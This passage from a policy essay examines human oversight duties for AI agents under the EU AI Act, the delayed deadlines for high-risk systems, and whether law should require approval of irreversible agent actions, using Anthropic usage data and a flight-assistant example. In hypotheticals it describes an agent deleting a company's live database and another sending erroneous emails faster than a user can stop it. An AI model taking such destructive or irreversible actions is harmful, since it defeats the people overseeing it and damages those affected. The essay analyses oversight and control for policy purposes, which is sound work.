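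Two articles divide responsibility for oversight. European Commission's *Article 14* deals mainly with design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
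- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer generally has to tell them so.

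Here, unlike under the human-review test, the recruiter's approval of all 200 of her agent's rejection emails doesn't remove the duties, because screening job applicants is a high-risk use. The provider has to let her examine and override the ranking. Her employer has to give her the training and authority to do so, and must tell the candidates about the system.

Article 14's provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and research has found that training and instructions don't prevent it. An employer could put a warning on the screen and still have a recruiter who accepts every ranking. The article could be read more strictly, since it also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers know that people click through prompts, so a regulator could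 reasonably ask them for evidence that their designs account for this.

Deployers also need better evidence of human oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof. A chart shows who has the job, but not whether that person has the competence, training and authority to do it. The reviewer tests that Hsu and colleagues propose would be much better evidence, though the Act doesn't specifically require them.

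These duties are law, but they do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act shortly before the rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments came into force on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets these new dates:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
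|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Agents change often, so there will probably be disputes about which updates count as significant.

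The amendments mention "Agentic AI" as an example of an emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but they attach no oversight duty to the term.

The stakes approach leaves out systems that can do serious damage in an unlisted field. Nannini and colleagues list transparency and cybersecurity rules for coding agents, but no automatic high-risk classification. An agent that deletes a company's live database might therefore fall outside Articles 14 and 26. The flight assistant would also fall outside them, since booking one's own trip isn't a high-risk use.

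### Should the law require approval?

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. On this view, a rule should require that people be able to monitor and stop an agent, without prescribing how they supervise it.

Agents can also ask people to make decisions. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. A question about which approach to take is harder to answer without thinking than a yes-or-no prompt, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

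The power to intervene does little good if the agent acts faster than a person can respond. If an agent sends a wrong email every two seconds and its user needs 30 seconds to notice and press stop, fifteen emails will have gone out that she can't retrieve. A single irreversible payment would be complete before she could respond.

Artzt and deVadoss want the law to require human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about jobs, housing, health care, finance and public benefits. They also reject oversight in which a person could intervene in theory but lacks the information, authority or time to do so.

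The AI Act already requires this kind of approval in one area. If a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on camera, the deployer can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border control and asylum systems are exempt where the law treats the requirement as disproportionate. This exemption removes the second check in some of the cases where a mistake could harm a person the most.

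The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a rule for irreversible actions would require far fewer approvals than a rule for every action. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that rate held for the programmer with 200 actions a day, she would have to approve an average of 1.6 a day. Reviewing those with the full log from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues would take about a minute, compared with more than two hours for all 200.

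The 0.8% figure is a rough guide, because Claude classified the calls and about half came from software engineering. An agent that handles travel or payments would have a higher rate. The figure also leaves out reversible actions that affect someone's rights, such as refusing a benefit that an official could later restore. But even at ten times the rate, the programmer would have 16 approvals a day, which would take about ten minutes.

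This is a strong reason to require approval for irreversible actions, but a weak reason to require it for every action. There should be exceptions where waiting would itself cause harm. Hsu and colleagues describe a card-fraud system that must accept or decline a payment within milliseconds, too fast for a person to review. Fixed limits and a tested safe state make more sense there. Hsu and colleagues think such a system, if well designed, may be safer than one with an unreliable human fallback.

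For decisions that affect people's rights, when a person approves the decision matters as much as whether approval is required. In recruitment, a person should review the ranking of candidates before rejections go out. The deployer should also have to show that this review works, or the rule will produce more approvals without better decisions.

### The flight assistant under each definition

The table applies the four approaches to the traveller's trip, with AB 316 added because it applies under all of them.

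| Definition | Duty | Who bears it | Evidence required | Remaining gap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Show that approvals involve real review | Provider, since the traveller can't test herself | Tests of the 4 prompts on sample users, including planted errors | Doesn't show that she read them | Proposal |
| Capability | Keep logs, limit access and provide a safe stop | Provider builds them; the traveller sets her limits | A test payment above the limit; interruption at each stage | She may get a flight she didn't want | Proposals and voluntary guidance |
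| Delegated authority | Act with care and loyalty, and keep records | Provider | Action log, alternatives considered and any commission | No rule on who bears the loss; the airline's site may not be covered | Bill, S. 5051 |
| Stakes | Design for effective oversight and assign competent overseers | Provider and deployer of high-risk systems | Tests of oversight, training records and logs | Doesn't cover this trip | EU law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 |
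| Any AI, under AB 316 | None before the event; no defence that the AI acted autonomously | Anyone sued who developed, modified or used the AI | Causation, foreseeability and each party's fault | The traveller's approval may count against her | California law since January 2026 |

If the traveller turns off the prompts halfway through the rebooking, the assistant loses its exemption as a tool in the human-review row. The duties in the other rows don't change.
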